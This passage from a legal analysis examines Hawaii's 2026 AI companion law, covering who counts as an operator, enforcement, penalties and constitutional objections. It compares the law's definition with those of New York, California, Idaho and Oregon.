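|---|---|---|
| A, which supplies the model | Not liable for B's system | Not liable for B's system |
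| B, which builds the companion | Operator | Operator if selling through C counts as making it available to the public |
| C, which resells it | Operator | Not an operator if it changes only the name |
| The app store | Not an operator | Not an operator |

B is clearly an operator if it also sells the companion directly. If it sells only through C, B could truthfully say that C makes the companion available, and C could truthfully say that B developed it. On the narrowest reading, nobody would then owe the users anything.

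A court could avoid that result consistently with the text, because the Act doesn't require an operator to deal with the public directly. B's argument is weakest if the conversations run on its own servers, because C's customers are all using a system that B runs. The argument is stronger if B delivered the software and left C to run it. But C would then have to maintain the software, and if C rewrote the character or added evening check-ins, it would become a developer too. The definition doesn't prevent B and C from both being operators.

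B could not escape responsibility by blaming A's model for what the companion said. For some outputs the Act requires only "reasonable measures", so B could point to its tests and filters. But B must "not allow" outputs that discourage a known minor from leaving, without that qualification. If A updated its model and the companion began begging teenagers to stay, B could be in breach without having changed anything. B would be wise to have A agree to notify it of updates. B would also need records from C, because an operator must report how many crisis referrals it made, and C might hold the conversations.

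### Chatbots without accounts

A chatbot with no accounts or profiles arguably has no "users" and so can't be an AI companion. Few companions could work that way, since a system has to identify people to keep information about each of them.

Some products could recognize people without a login, for example by storing memories under a code in the browser. A regulator could call those memories a profile the person generates by chatting. This argument is stronger than the one about a child whose mother set up a toy, because here the person who talks to the system also creates the record. The company would answer that the Senate deleted guests and temporary accounts from the definition in February. But a record that lasts for months is hardly temporary, and a regulator could say that someone the system recognizes every evening is no longer a guest.

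Many services make registration optional. Such a service can be an AI companion because of the relationship it simulates with registered users, and its operator then owes guests some protection too. The general notice depends on what "a reasonable person interacting with" the companion would believe, so a guest can be entitled to it. The rules for minors protect only users, not guests. The crisis protocol is also worded to cover only "user prompts", but an operator would be reckless to build one that ignored a suicidal guest.

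### Models that people run at home

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Someone who rebuilds GPT-4o for private use is not an operator, and neither is a man who turns an open-weight model into a girlfriend on his own computer. His project does not make the company that published the model an operator either. The model stores nothing between sessions, so it lacks the memory feature without added software.

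The hard case is someone who publishes a complete companion for others to install, with a character, a memory and scheduled questions about the user's day. If the software asks each person to create a profile, its publisher appears to be an operator, even if the download is free. The publisher could include a crisis protocol in the software, though users could remove it. The annual report would be harder to produce, because the publisher could count the software's referrals only by collecting information from people's homes.

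Hobbyists who sell nothing would find it difficult to argue that they fall outside section 480-2, which concerns "trade or commerce," because the Act declares any violation to be an unfair or deceptive practice in the conduct of trade or commerce. But a state with limited staff would have little reason to pursue them first.

### Who can sue

The Hawaii Office of Consumer Protection and the state attorney general can both enforce the Act in court. *About OCP*, published by the office, describes it as the primary agency for investigating and prosecuting unfair or deceptive practices. The attorney general has overlapping authority. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *State AGs and Consumer Protection*, the office's director does not report to the attorney general, so the two have to agree on who takes which case. Counties cannot bring these cases.

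The conference committee deleted House Draft 3's enforcement clause. The state can still sue, because a violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice and general consumer law applies. According to the notes to section 480-2 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, *Unfair competition, practices, declared unlawful*, one federal court held that a technical violation of the Truth in Lending Act did not automatically violate that section. An operator cannot make the same argument about Act 248, because the link to unfair or deceptive practices is express.

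Consumers can normally sue under section 480-2 as well, but the Act provides that nothing in it creates a private right to sue or supports one "under any other law". A mother could not win a consumer claim merely by proving that a companion's operator had no crisis protocol. She could still sue over a false advertisement or a defective product if she could prove her claim without relying on the Act. For a physical injury, she would probably need a legal basis other than section 480-2, because a federal court has held that the section does not allow personal injury claims.

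Under House Draft 3, which was harsher on its face, "no person, including a consumer" could bring a private action to enforce the section or support one under any other law. William Caron, who had welcomed the end of the exemptions, feared that this would protect companies even from existing consumer law. The final wording makes that reading less likely. His other objection, that families must wait for agencies that cannot pursue every case, still applies. Jai Jaisimha, who has worked at Amazon and Microsoft, told the same April 1 hearing that potential legal liability is a major consideration when companies decide whether to pay for safety changes.

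A typical case would probably start with a complaint. *Investigations*, in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, lets the office's director subpoena witnesses and documents, and serve companies outside Hawaii if the state's courts have jurisdiction over them. In a dispute over the definition, the director could use this power to get a company's design plans and test results. The state does not have to warn a company before suing it, and Kelley Drye reports that no statute of limitations applies to the state's consumer cases.

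If the case went to judgment, the court would decide whether the product was an AI companion and whether the defendant was its operator. Section 480-2 requires courts to consider decisions of the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator. Those decisions could help courts judge what misleads people, but they offer little help in interpreting words like "sustained". Many disputes may never produce a ruling, because the office also resolves complaints informally. A company might end the matter by removing a feature, and its competitors would learn nothing about what the Act covers.

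### Penalties

Section 480-3.1 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, *Civil penalty*, sets the basic penalty. In the 2021 edition, the penalty is $500 to $10,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If an operator had no crisis protocol for 100 days and a court counted one violation a day, the total would be between $50,000 and $1 million.

The total could be far higher. Mana Moriarty, the office's director, said at a webinar that several violations can occur in one day, according to Kelley Drye. If a company failed to notify 1,000 people in one day and a court counted each failure as a separate violation, the minimum penalty for that day would be $500,000. A company that honestly misread the definition would still owe at least the minimum, because the state does not have to prove intent.

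The deleted clause in House Draft 3 set a penalty of $1,000 per violation, up to $1 million per operator. That limit applied only to the clause's penalty, and the draft also let the state use remedies from other laws, so the general penalties might have applied anyway. An operator could still have argued that the legislature had chosen a special, lower scale for chatbots. Without the clause, the text gives no basis for that argument, and the general penalty has no overall limit.

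The state has several other powers:

- Under Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Injunction by attorney general* and a separate section, Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Injunction*, it can ask a court to order a company to stop.
- A company that disobeys an order under chapter 480 faces another $500 to $10,000 under Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Penalty*, and a continuing failure to obey a final order counts again each day.
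- In the office's cases, a court can order restitution to consumers under Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Restitution*, and can make directors or officers who took part in the violation personally liable for it.
- If a violation targets or injures someone aged 62 or older, a court can add up to $10,000 per violation under Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Additional civil penalties for consumer frauds committed against elders*.

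The extra penalty for harm to older people is relevant to a robot such as ElliQ, whose owners are mostly in that age group. In setting the amount, a court must consider whether poor health or impaired understanding made the person more vulnerable. These sections set no extra penalty for harm to children, although children were the legislature's main concern.

### Rules, guidance and money

Act 248 does not require any agency to write rules, but the Office of Consumer Protection already has general power to do so. *General functions, powers, and duties*, a section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, allows the office's director to adopt rules that "define with specificity" which acts are unfair or deceptive. The office could probably use this power to explain when a question is unsolicited, or whether a reseller that edits a character has developed it. A rule could not add products that the statute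 leaves out, and a court could disagree with the office's reading. The health department will receive operators' annual reports, but the Act gives it no power to decide who must file one.

As of early December 2026, news outlets do not appear to have reported any guidance on the definition or any enforcement of the Act. Courts in other states have had little time to interpret AI companion laws. Tobey and colleagues report that by September 2026, such laws were in effect only in Hawaii, New York and California.

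The office may also lack staff for this work. In testimony published with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's, it asked legislators on April 1 for $450,000 to hire a technologist, an attorney and an investigator. It said a technologist would help it collect evidence and ask questions about new technologies. The Act appropriates no money, so any such funding would have to come through the state budget or another law.

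A technologist would be especially useful in enforcing this law, because proving that a product has the three features may take repeated testing and someone who understands the company's records. Without a technologist, the office would have good reason to start with products like Replika, whose makers publicly describe those features, and leave general assistants for later.

### Suits against OpenAI

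Eight states, not including Hawaii, sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated cases. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products are safe. They also cite ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. OpenAI said it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do so, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

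These cases suggest how Hawaii could avoid the hardest question about general assistants. If OpenAI had misled people in Hawaii about safety, the state could sue under section 480-2 without proving that ChatGPT is an AI companion. The Act preserves duties under other laws, so falling outside its definition does not exempt a company from them. However, the state could not use section 480-2 to enforce the Act's specific duties, such as the rule on unpredictable rewards.

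A Hawaii mother filed a separate federal case against OpenAI on October 13 over personal information that her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son gave ChatGPT, Maxwell (2026) reports in *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data*. She alleges that ChatGPT's memory and follow-up questions encouraged children to reveal more. Both resemble features in the Act, but the case is about parental consent and data collection, so a court could resolve it without deciding what an AI companion is.

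### Vagueness and free speech

CCIA, a technology trade group, complained that the bill's earlier definition was vague. The final definition is narrower, but an operator could still object that it doesn't say how many questions about feelings make a product an AI companion, or when a dialogue becomes "ongoing".

Hawaii's best reply is that a law can give fair notice of what it mainly covers even if some cases are difficult. Luka, for example, has little reason to doubt that the Act covers Replika. The state could also point out that the Act is a civil law. An operator could respond by citing a 2020 federal appeals decision, summarized in the notes to section 480-3.1, that described a Hawaii consumer case against drug companies as "quasi-criminal". The court was deciding whether federal judges should interfere, so the decision doesn't establish that the Act must be as precise as a criminal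 law. But it gives the operator some support, particularly when the penalties could reach millions of dollars. A clear rule from the Office of Consumer Protection would weaken the objection.

The free-speech objection is more serious. The definition depends partly on what a system talks about, since it counts questions about emotion but not questions about hotels. Courts are generally suspicious of laws that single out speech by its subject. Some duties, such as the rule against discouraging a minor from leaving, also restrict what a companion may say. An operator would argue that a character's lines deserve the same protection as those in a novel or a game.

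The state would reply that the Act regulates how a company designs a product. It applies only when a system combines those conversations with memory and a simulated relationship, and an operator can still offer adults a companion that discusses anything from grief to politics. Several duties, including screen-time tools and annual reports, have little effect on speech. The Act also requires a company to disclose that a companion is AI, and courts generally accept a requirement to state a fact more readily than a ban on speaking.

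The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General told legislators that the state has a strong interest in protecting minors from manipulative, deceptive or unsafe design. That interest best supports the rules for known minors. It is a weaker justification for duties toward adults, which the state would have to defend as ways to prevent deception and suicide. Narrowing the scope from all conversational services to companions makes the duties easier to justify because it ties them more closely to the harm.

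Court decisions on chatbots offer limited guidance so far. At the April 1 hearing, Imua Alliance described the case of a Florida mother who said a Character.AI chatbot contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge let her lawsuit proceed in May 2025 despite an early constitutional challenge, and the parties settled in January 2026. The ruling suggests that a company cannot count on a free speech defense to get such a case dismissed early. But she was suing over a death, and the judge was not reviewing a law that tells companies how to run their chatbots.

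If a court struck down one duty, the Act's severability clause would keep the others in force. A ruling that the definition was too vague would do much more damage, because every duty depends on that definition.

When an operator raises these objections may also determine which court hears them. In the 2020 case, the drug companies asked a federal court to stop Hawaii's suit on free-speech grounds, and the appeals court held that federal judges could not interfere. An operator that Hawaii had already sued would therefore probably have to make its constitutional arguments in state court. An operator that wanted a federal ruling would have to sue before Hawaii did, and it might have to concede that its product could be an AI companion to show that the Act threatened it.

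## How do other states' definitions sort the same products?

Hawaii's definition of an AI companion matches the one in New York's 2025 law almost word for word, so most products fall under both laws or neither. California and Idaho use broader definitions that probably cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. A second New York law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers nearly every generative AI chatbot. Although Idaho's definition is broader than Hawaii's, Idaho's law probably exempts a wellness chatbot inside a meditation app, while Hawaii's probably covers it.

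### New York's law of 2025

New York's first law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025, less than six months before Hawaii's negotiators settled on their definition. The Hawaii State Legislature's definition has 75 words after "means", and all but one appear in the same order in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025). In the list of technologies, New York has "and/or" where Hawaii has "or". The two laws differ more in the provisions around the defining sentence.

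| Provision | New York, 2025 | Hawaii, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | Three, joined by "and/or" | The same three, joined by "or" |
| Design clause | "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" | Identical |
| Memory, question and dialogue features | Joined by "and" | Identical |
| Meaning of "human relationships" | A list of examples | None |
| Exempt products | Three kinds | None |
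| User | Anyone in the state who uses the companion for personal use, apart from the operator and its agents | Anyone who has or generates an account or profile |
| Operator | Anyone who operates or provides the companion | Anyone who develops it and makes it available to the public |

The one changed word has some bearing on whether a system needs all three features. New York's drafters wrote "and/or" in the list of technologies, where any combination would do, but "and" in the list of features, which suggests that they meant to require every feature. Hawaii's negotiators adopted a text with "or" in place of "and/or" but with the same "and". A regulator could answer that they relied on section 1-18, under which "or" can also mean "and", to preserve New York's meaning. But they did not need section 1-18 for that, because "or" in a list like this one ordinarily allows more than one item.

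New York's definition lists intimate, romantic and platonic "interactions or companionship" as examples of human relationships, without limiting the term to them. Hawaii's has no such clause, but a court can still read "relationship" to cover friendship and romance. The negotiators probably didn't omit the clause to exclude either, since the findings they added warn about simulated companionship. The omission could matter for less typical products, such as a therapist-like chatbot. A New York regulator could describe conversations with one as platonic interactions, while a Hawaii regulator would have to argue from the word "relationship" alone.

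### The exemptions that Hawaii left out

New York's law exempts a system that a business uses solely for customer service, or strictly to tell people about its products and their accounts. It also exempts a system that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity. Adding these exemptions to Hawaii's Act would change few results, because the Act does not cover ordinary customer service bots or staff-only tools.

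New York's remaining exemption could matter more. It covers any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance, and "primarily" is much easier to satisfy than "solely". Suppose OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, began to text their owners regularly about how they were feeling. In New York, OpenAI could argue that it designs and markets dots mainly to get tasks done, and a court that agreed would have to exempt them even if they had all three features. In Hawaii, OpenAI would instead have to show that dots did not meet the definition.

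A Hawaii regulator might conclude from the omission that Hawaii's definition covers service bots. An exemption normally removes something that a definition would otherwise include, so New York's legislators may have thought that their definition, which uses the same words, could cover these bots. But legislatures also write exemptions to reassure businesses that were never at much risk, which weakens the argument. A bot that only tracks parcels lacks the question feature in both states' definitions.

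The lack of exemptions in Hawaii's law is hard to call an oversight. The House had already deleted the bill's own list of exemptions, and the negotiators then adopted New York's definition without New York's list. They may have taken the wording from another state, but the other states with similar definitions have exemptions too. A court would therefore have no good reason to read New York's exemptions into Hawaii's law.

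### Whose users and operators?

Hawaii's definition of a user came from a different kind of law, one that regulates conversational AI services. Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, for example, defines an account holder as someone who "has or opens an account or profile" to use a chatbot service. Hawaii's bill had similar wording when it still regulated conversational AI services, and the negotiators kept it when they replaced the product definition. The Act therefore combines New York's idea of a companion with an account rule that New York does not have.

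The difference affects people who never registered. A girl whose mother set up her talking bear is a user in New York, because she uses it for personal purposes. In Hawaii, the bear's maker can argue that only the mother is a user. The same difference applies to people who use a chatbot that needs no account.

New York also covers a company that provides a companion that another company built. A reseller that changes only the name would be an operator there, but not in Hawaii. California, Idaho and Oregon likewise cover companies that make a chatbot available without developing it. *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a survey of twelve state laws, states that any organization that makes a bot available to users is responsible for compliance, but Hawaii's text does not support that for resellers.

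### Could New York's practice help a Hawaii court?

When a legislature copies another state's statute, courts often presume it also adopted the meaning the other state's courts had already given the words. That presumption is of little use here because New York's courts had hardly had time to interpret the law by April 2026. A Hawaii court could still find later New York decisions persuasive, particularly on what makes a question unsolicited, but they would not be evidence of what Hawaii's legislators intended.

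Official guidance is also thin. Tobey and colleagues reported in September 2026 that no other state had interpretive guidance comparable to Colorado's proposed rules. The New York governor's announcement, which the radio company Flack Broadcasting reposted as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, describes companions as systems that may remember personal details, adapt their personality to users' preferences, and aim to keep users engaged. That description fits ChatGPT almost as well as Replika, so it cannot help a court tell them apart. Attorney General Letitia James, who enforces the law, promised to act against companies with unsafe products, according to the public radio station WSHU (2025), but her promise does not help identify which products are companions.

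A Hawaii court should be most careful with New York material where the two statutes differ. For example, if a New York judge dismissed a case because a product was primarily a research tool, the decision would rest on an exemption that Hawaii lacks. A dismissal because the product never asked about emotions unprompted would rest on reasoning that applies directly in Hawaii.

### California's test of capability

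California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 1, 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition does not require the chatbot to have been designed for companionship and does not mention questions about emotion.

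The law has three exemptions:

- a bot used only for customer service, business operations, internal research, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information;
- a video game bot that can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- a stand-alone voice assistant that does not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses.

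The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* suggested that SB 243 might influence other states. Hawaii's Act has much in common with it, including an identical definition of "artificial intelligence" and a general notice that is required only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. But Hawaii followed New York in deciding which products to cover.

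California has since expanded its protections for children. Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Its definition of an operator excludes colleges that offer a chatbot exclusively for educational settings and employers that offer one exclusively to their personnel, but the chatbot remains a companion chatbot.

### Conversational AI services in Idaho, and Oregon's different model

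Idaho's law, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, is an example of what Hawaii's bill might have become if negotiators had kept its central term. Its definition shares a core phrase with Hawaii's drafts, "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", and its nine exemptions include close versions of the six in Hawaii's first draft. Idaho also exempts, among others, video game bots that reply only about the game and bots used only for customer service or productivity.

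Idaho exempts products that people can use only if they have "a commercial agreement, enterprise contract, or similar business arrangement" with the operator. Someone who pays for a virtual girlfriend has arguably made a commercial agreement, so the operator of a companion app with no free version might claim the exemption. A court would probably limit the clause to dealings between businesses, since the other two items on the list suggest that reading. Hawaii has no such clause, so the argument would fail there.

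Colorado, Iowa and Nebraska use the same kind of definition as Idaho. Tobey and colleagues' survey also puts Connecticut in this group, but Eichen and Leong's survey puts it with California and Washington, as a state that defines companions by what they can do.

Oregon's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not regulate conversational AI services. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) follows New York's model, with a design clause and three features joined by "and", but it puts "platonic, intimate or romantic relationship or companionship" into the definition itself, where New York lists similar terms in a separate clause. It also broadens the question feature to cover unprompted questions that "suggest or concern emotional topics". "How is the divorce going?" clearly concerns an emotional topic, whereas a company in Hawaii could argue that it asks for news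 and is not based on emotion.

Oregon's rewriting also made the design requirement apply grammatically to the algorithms instead of the whole system. Its definition refers to algorithms that recognize emotion "and that are designed to simulate" a relationship, and the plural "are" does not fit the singular "system". Hawaii's wording lets a court apply "designed" to the whole system, which is the more sensible reading in both states.

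### New York's law of 2026

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second chatbot law on October 28, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to a "covered AI companion", defined as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The term includes, but is not limited to, AI companions as defined in the 2025 law. A system can qualify without simulating a relationship, remembering users or seeming human.

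The law can be this broad because it works differently from Hawaii's. It lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" features and forbids operators to provide any of them unless they have established, by an approved method, that the user is not a minor. In practice, the prohibition can also affect adults whose age the operator has not checked, although Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes it as applying when a chatbot interacts with a child.

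Several of the features that New York bans chatbots from using with minors resemble those in Hawaii's definition. One is asking an unprompted or unsolicited question about emotion that goes beyond a direct response. Another is using "matters personal to the user", or information about the user's health or well-being, that the system learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. Hawaii uses such features to help decide whether a product is an AI companion, while New York's ban applies to a much larger group of chatbots.

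The new law also strengthens the argument that Hawaii's list requires all three features. New York's legislators wrote "one or more" when a single unsafe feature was enough, but they used "and" in the 2025 definition that Hawaii copied. This adds only a little to the argument, because it is evidence of how New York drafts laws rather than what Hawaii's legislators intended.

New York's attorney general may make rules under the 2026 law. A rule explaining when a question is unsolicited would interpret almost exactly the words in Hawaii's definition, so a Hawaii court could reasonably consider it. Such a rule might be badly needed. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, as saying it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Hawaii's courts will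 face the same difficulty with "a direct response". But the rule might be less useful in Hawaii if the attorney general reads the words broadly to protect children, because Hawaii's definition also applies to products for adults.

### Four products under six definitions

The table below applies each definition to a companion app like Replika, a general assistant that remembers people but seldom asks about their feelings unprompted, a retailer's bot that uses a language model to answer questions about orders, and a wellness chatbot like Ebb in the Headspace meditation app.

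| Law | Companion app | General assistant | Retailer's service bot | Wellness chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 2026 | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| New York, 2025 | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Oregon, 2026 | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| California, 2025 | Covered | Probably covered | Exempt | Probably covered |
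| Idaho, 2026 | Covered | Very likely covered | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| New York, 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered, but exempt from the ban if it cannot answer off-topic | Covered |

The companion app is covered everywhere because it simulates a relationship by design, can sustain one, and consists mainly of conversation.

The laws differ most on general assistants. Hawaii's law, Oregon's law and New York's 2025 law probably exclude them, both through the words "designed to simulate" and by requiring that a system ask unprompted questions. Eichen and Leong expect the question requirement to be the main limit on these laws, since a system that does not raise emotional subjects unprompted may fall outside them.

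California's definition uses "capable of" in place of both of Hawaii's conditions. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a chatbot can qualify if it can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs when prompted. If a man tells ChatGPT to play a girlfriend called Maya, that probably doesn't change ChatGPT's status in Hawaii, because he wrote the character himself. In California, ChatGPT's ability to play Maya for months is evidence that it meets the definition. While SB 243 was still a bill, the lawyers VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warned about the definition's breadth in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*.

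OpenAI can also argue that ChatGPT falls outside California's definition. A California legislative analysis contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini" with Replika and Character.AI, which their makers market as companions. This is some evidence that lawmakers mainly had companion apps in mind, though the analysis concerned an earlier version of the bill that still required independent audits. The enacted definition does not mention marketing, and a court would be reluctant to add that criterion.

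Idaho's word "primarily" is a weak basis for excluding general assistants. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT also makes slides and analyzes data, but people do nearly all of this by conversing with it. The productivity exemption applies to a chatbot used "only" for the listed purposes, and people use ChatGPT for other purposes too. The case for coverage is stronger under New York's 2026 law, because general assistants plainly give ongoing, adaptive responses.

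Exemptions matter more for the retailer's bot in some states than in others. In Hawaii, the bot falls outside the definition because it does not simulate a relationship. In Idaho, it might well count as software that primarily simulates conversation, but the customer service exemption excludes it. California's exemption also matters, because a bot built on a general language model might be able to comfort a lonely shopper, even if the retailer never wanted it to.

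New York's 2026 law is the strictest for customer-service bots. It exempts them only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose", so a bot that would write a poem on request loses the exemption. That bot could then break the law by telling a shopper of unknown age that it loves her sweater, because the law lists outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions as an unsafe feature.

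The Hawaii, Oregon and 2025 New York laws probably cover the wellness chatbot because it remembers members, checks in on them and talks about their lives. Oregon's exemption for software used solely to support patient care "in a facility" does not fit an app for people at home. In California, the maker might argue that the chatbot isn't covered because it meets emotional needs and not social ones, but that distinction is hard to draw for a product advertised as a best friend.

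Idaho probably exempts the same chatbot because it is "a feature within another software application" and that application is not itself a conversational service. Snapchat's My AI could be exempt for the same reason. Grok's companions could not, because the Grok app is a conversational service. Idaho's law would probably cover Ebb too if Headspace released it as a separate app, unless a court accepted that mental health is a narrow and discrete topic.

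### How other states' rules could change Hawaii's answer

Companies often build one version of a product for the whole country, so another state's law may affect whether Hawaii's applies. Suppose a companion app's maker complies with New York's 2026 law by stopping the app everywhere from asking teenagers unprompted questions about their feelings. If the teenage version counts as a separate system, it falls outside Hawaii's Act because it no longer asks those questions. The maker would not have to give Hawaii's teenagers the Act's break reminders or screen-time tools, although the app would also have lost one of the behaviors that worried the legislature.

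Adam's Law could have a similar but weaker effect. From July 1, 2027, operators that allow child users must generally turn off memory of past conversations for those users by default, and only a parent can turn it on. A company that did this nationwide would still have built the memory feature and offered it to families, so it would have a harder time arguing that its system lacked the feature in Hawaii.

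### Is Hawaii the only state without exemptions?

Tobey and colleagues found that, of twelve state laws, only Hawaii's has no exceptions for business or other narrow uses. The laws of the four other states compared here support that finding. New York's 2025 law, California's SB 243 and Oregon's law each exempt three kinds of product, Idaho's exempts nine, and Hawaii's exempts none. New York's 2026 law, which Hochul signed after their article appeared, also exempts some service and workplace systems from its ban.

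Eichen and Leong's survey states that "each" of the twelve laws carves out specific uses. This is true of the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Nebraska, Rhode Island and Washington, but not of Hawaii's. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) is more accurate, stating that most of the laws exempt systems whose main purpose is not companionship. Its account of the definitions is less accurate, because it describes the laws as generally covering systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship, which is true of Hawaii's but not of California's or Idaho's.

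The finding also makes Hawaii look more unusual than it is. According to Eichen and Leong, Georgia and Washington withdraw the customer-service exemption from bots that sustain relationships across interactions, elicit emotional responses, or both. A store whose bot befriends lonely customers could therefore be covered in those states as well as in Hawaii. In New York and Oregon, the store would have to argue that it still used the bot "solely" for customer service to qualify for the exemption.
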